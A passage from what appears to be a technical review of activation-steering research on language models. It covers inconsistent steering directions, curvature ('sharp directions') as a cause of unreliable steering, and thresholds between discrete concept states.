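But Braun's suspicion that this explains the unreliable behaviours goes beyond the evidence. The differences can also point in different directions because the activations are noisy, or because a dataset mixes several behaviours that each have their own straight direction. Braun didn't fit curves or test curved steering, and acknowledges that the results are correlations. Another experiment in the thesis suggests that directional agreement isn't what makes steering succeed. Adding instructions or examples to the training prompts made the individual differences point in more similar directions, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable.

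Braun also found directions that completely separated the two groups, even in datasets that were hard to steer. Each dataset had 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each, and a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups when there are more coordinates than points. The separation therefore isn't evidence of a hidden straight representation.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) proposes an explanation that doesn't involve curved representations. It measures how quickly the effect of steering changes as the vector changes. Near a given vector, a further push of size t along some direction changes the loss (which is lower when the model shows the intended behaviour) by roughly

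gt + ½ct²

where g is the slope and c is the curvature. Suppose g = −0.5 and c = 4. A push of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.03, but a push of 0.5 raises it by 0.25. Directions with large c are "sharp", because a small push along them can reverse its own effect.

Steering along sharp directions moved behaviour the wrong way for 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. Removing the sharp part of a steering vector shortened it by less than 3% in typical settings, but reduced the curvature along it by a median factor of 4. This curvature describes how the network responds to steering, and it can be large even if the concept itself lies on a straight line, so unreliable steering is not enough to show that a representation is curved.

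### Steering between discrete states

If a concept has discrete states, steering means pushing an activation across a boundary. A push that stays within a plateau has little effect, one that crosses the boundary changes the state, and pushing further mostly adds side effects. In this case, steering strength doesn't measure how much of the concept is present.

Averaging can hide thresholds. Suppose ten prompts switch from one state to another at steering strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each prompt switches abruptly, but the share that has switched rises steadily from 10% to 100%, so a graph of the average looks gradual. Wurgaft and colleagues plot their output paths as averages over 16 prompts, so averaging could account for some of the paths' smoothness. Plotting each prompt separately would show whether it does.

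The best strength would also differ from prompt to prompt, because activations start at different distances from the boundary. Instead of choosing one strength for all prompts, one could increase the push on each prompt until the state changes. One could also skip the path and replace the relevant part of the activation with the centroid of the target state, as in patching.

A pullback metric would still be useful in this case. Moving within a plateau would add almost no length, so nearly all of the distance between two states would lie at the boundaries. Finding the shortest path would then mainly mean choosing which boundaries to cross, because a path's shape within each region would hardly affect its length. For weekdays, the metric would have to come from an early layer, where steering produces steps.
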